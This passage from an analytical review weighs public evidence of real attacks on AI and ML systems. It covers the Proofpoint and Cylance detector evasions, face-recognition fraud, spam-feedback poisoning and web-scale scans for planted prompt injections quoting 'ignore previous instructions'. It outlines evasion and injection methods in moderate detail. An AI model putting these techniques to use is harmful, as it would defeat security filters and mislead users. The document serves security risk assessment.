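Low-effort evasion can also make a phishing page less convincing. In a study of 470 people, Yuan and colleagues found that participants spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues describe most of the evasive pages they received as "poorly crafted". When they showed a selection of the pages to 126 people who didn't know the study was about phishing, some of the better ones still fooled most participants, including IT experts.

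The argument has held up in at least one other area, network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a detector. An outsider can't see the detector's weights and usually can't query it. The measurements the detector uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. For example, sending more packets also changes the total amount of data.

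However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, test each version and keep the best, instead of using gradients. This is slower than following a gradient, but it exploits the same weakness in the model. Research on gradient attacks can therefore help a company even if criminals never use them.

### Proofpoint and Cylance

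In a 2019 test, two researchers evaded Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, where a recipient could read them. The researchers collected those scores and used them to train their own copy of the model. They then used the copy to find which words raised or lowered an email's score.

The Proofpoint case only partly fits the view that real attackers prefer methods that take little effort. It shows that training a substitute model, a standard research technique, can work against a commercial product. But the attack was practical because attackers could read the product's scores, and hiding them would have made it much harder.

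The other target was Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network to score files. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the software and found that it gave special treatment to files resembling certain trusted programs, including a video game. They added text from the game to the end of malicious files, which didn't change what the files did. All ten programs they chose from a list of the most common malware then passed Cylance's check, as did nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

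Taking the product apart required skill, but adding the text required almost none, so a criminal could easily have reused the method. Part of the weakness was in a rule that Cylance's developers had added to correct the model's false alarms. ATLAS classifies both attacks as exercises, so they are evidence only of what criminals could have done.

### Fraudsters and spammers

Criminals have made large sums by fooling face-recognition checks. ATLAS describes two people in China who bought high-quality photographs of faces, turned them into moving videos with an app, and used modified phones to feed the videos to a tax office's identity check in place of the camera's picture. They issued fake invoices and collected $77 million. In California, a man got past identity checks run by the company ID.me using stolen personal details and fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs. He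 received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

Both frauds were evasion in the broad sense, since the criminals altered a model's input to get a wrong answer, but neither involved a calculated perturbation. Both cases support Apruzzese and colleagues' argument and show that simple attacks can do serious damage.

Spammers have also tried data poisoning. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This attack is easy to attempt because Gmail has to accept reports from its users, and anyone can open an account.

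There is less evidence of poisoning in other settings. In one ATLAS incident, someone uploaded many altered versions of the same ransomware to VirusTotal, a site whose files security companies use to build detectors. Some of the files couldn't run, which suggests the aim was to confuse the detectors, but nobody established who uploaded them or whether they made any model worse.

### How much planted text is on the web?

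Prompt injection is easier to count than most attacks, because anyone can search public web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, plus a few thousand pages from two other sources. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and checked the matches, about half of which were harmless text such as tutorials. That left 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the main crawl, roughly one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction.

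The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
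| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues call the first group offensive, but many of those instructions probably came from website owners annoyed at companies copying their pages. The most common wording told the AI to return random numbers. Just over half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before a page. Normally only the people who run a site can set these headers, so an outside attacker is unlikely to have written those instructions.

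Few of the 13 models tested followed the hidden instructions. Over 5,200 trials, the attacks succeeded up to 8% of the time against smaller models that received a page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the model also received the page's structure, which helps it distinguish hidden text from the main content.

Google reported similar findings in April 2026. Its scan of the public web found mostly pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, and efforts by website owners to guide AI systems or keep them away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some commands that would have deleted a user's files, but these were crude and unlikely to work. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of pages, so the increase could be a handful of new cases or thousands.

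Some planted instructions are benign. For example, Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, begins an article on malicious instructions by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes.

These scans miss emails, private documents and most social media, and a search for known phrases won't find an attack in new wording. A criminal who wants a particular company's data would do better to send an email than to put instructions on a public page. The scans are good evidence that the open web contains few serious attempts at data theft, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks. For instance, neither scan would have found the malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder.

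### What companies report

In interviews that Microsoft researchers published in 2020, 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Raff, Benaroch and Farris note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust. The interviews are now mainly useful as history, since they predate ChatGPT and most of the security products on sale today.

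*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reported a larger survey, which asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and what outsiders could access. Each of the six most studied attacks was possible against some systems in use. But researchers often assumed that the attacker had access to information, such as the training data, that real attackers would seldom have.

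More recent surveys include direct questions about attacks, but their results differ widely. In a 2025 survey of 302 security leaders by the research company Gartner, 32% said their organisation had experienced a prompt-based attack on an AI application in the previous year. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which covered only organisations that had suffered one, found that 13% had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. One reason for the gap may be that a failed attempt to jailbreak a customer-service chatbot can count as an attack but not as a breach. Both surveys relied on answers that were not independently checked.

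To decide whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy, a company needs to know how often it is likely to be attacked, and these surveys don't show that. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should rely on other protections, such as changes to the system around the model, because many attacks are unlikely or can be stopped more cheaply that way. They make an exception where attacks are realistic and a successful one would be very costly.

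### Attacks on military AI

Public evidence about attacks on military AI is even scarcer, partly because governments keep such incidents secret. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), published for the UK Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to explore how attacks on military systems and critical infrastructure could affect relations between states.

One of RAND's main concerns is attribution. Suppose a country's surveillance system suddenly stops recognising another country's aircraft. The cause could be a deliberate attack or an ordinary AI failure. Even if the military finds signs of an attack, it may not know who was responsible, because groups other than states can also use these methods. RAND warns that this uncertainty could lead governments to mistrust each other or misjudge what is happening.

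RAND is also concerned about escalation. Some command and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant for the conventional side could accidentally affect nuclear command. The country under attack might then think its opponent was preparing a nuclear strike. RAND recommends that governments agree on clear red lines, keep communication channels open with their adversaries, and investigate significant incidents.

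The five scenarios show how an attack could cause a crisis, but they are not incident data and don't show how likely a crisis is. An earlier RAND report, from 2022, found that attacks designed to hide objects from AI were less of a risk to the US military than academic research implied. The attacks required too much knowledge of the target, and cheaper methods often worked better. Both reports can be right, because a country's defences can lose credibility if allies and enemies merely believe that its AI is easy to fool.

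### Which attacks have real victims?

| Type of attack | Public evidence of malicious use |
|---|---|
| Malicious software packages and model files | Strong: repeated thefts of passwords and computing power |
| Evasion by cheap methods | Strong: phishing pages and large identity frauds |
| Copying a model's abilities through its answers | Substantial but disputed: detailed accusations by US companies and agencies, which China rejects |
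| Prompt injection | Moderate: real planted instructions, but few confirmed losses |
| Poisoning through user feedback | Moderate: repeated attempts against Gmail |
| Poisoning a large model's training data | Little: propaganda sites, with no proof that they changed a model |
| Calculated perturbations, including stickers on road signs | Very little: almost all the evidence comes from researchers |
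| Hidden backdoors in weights, and attacks on AI chips | Very little: almost all the evidence comes from researchers |

The lack of evidence is more reassuring for some of these attacks than for others. If criminals were often causing crashes by putting stickers on road signs, investigators would probably have found some of the stickers. But a well-made backdoor leaves nothing to find until someone uses it, and even then the result may look like an ordinary error by the system.
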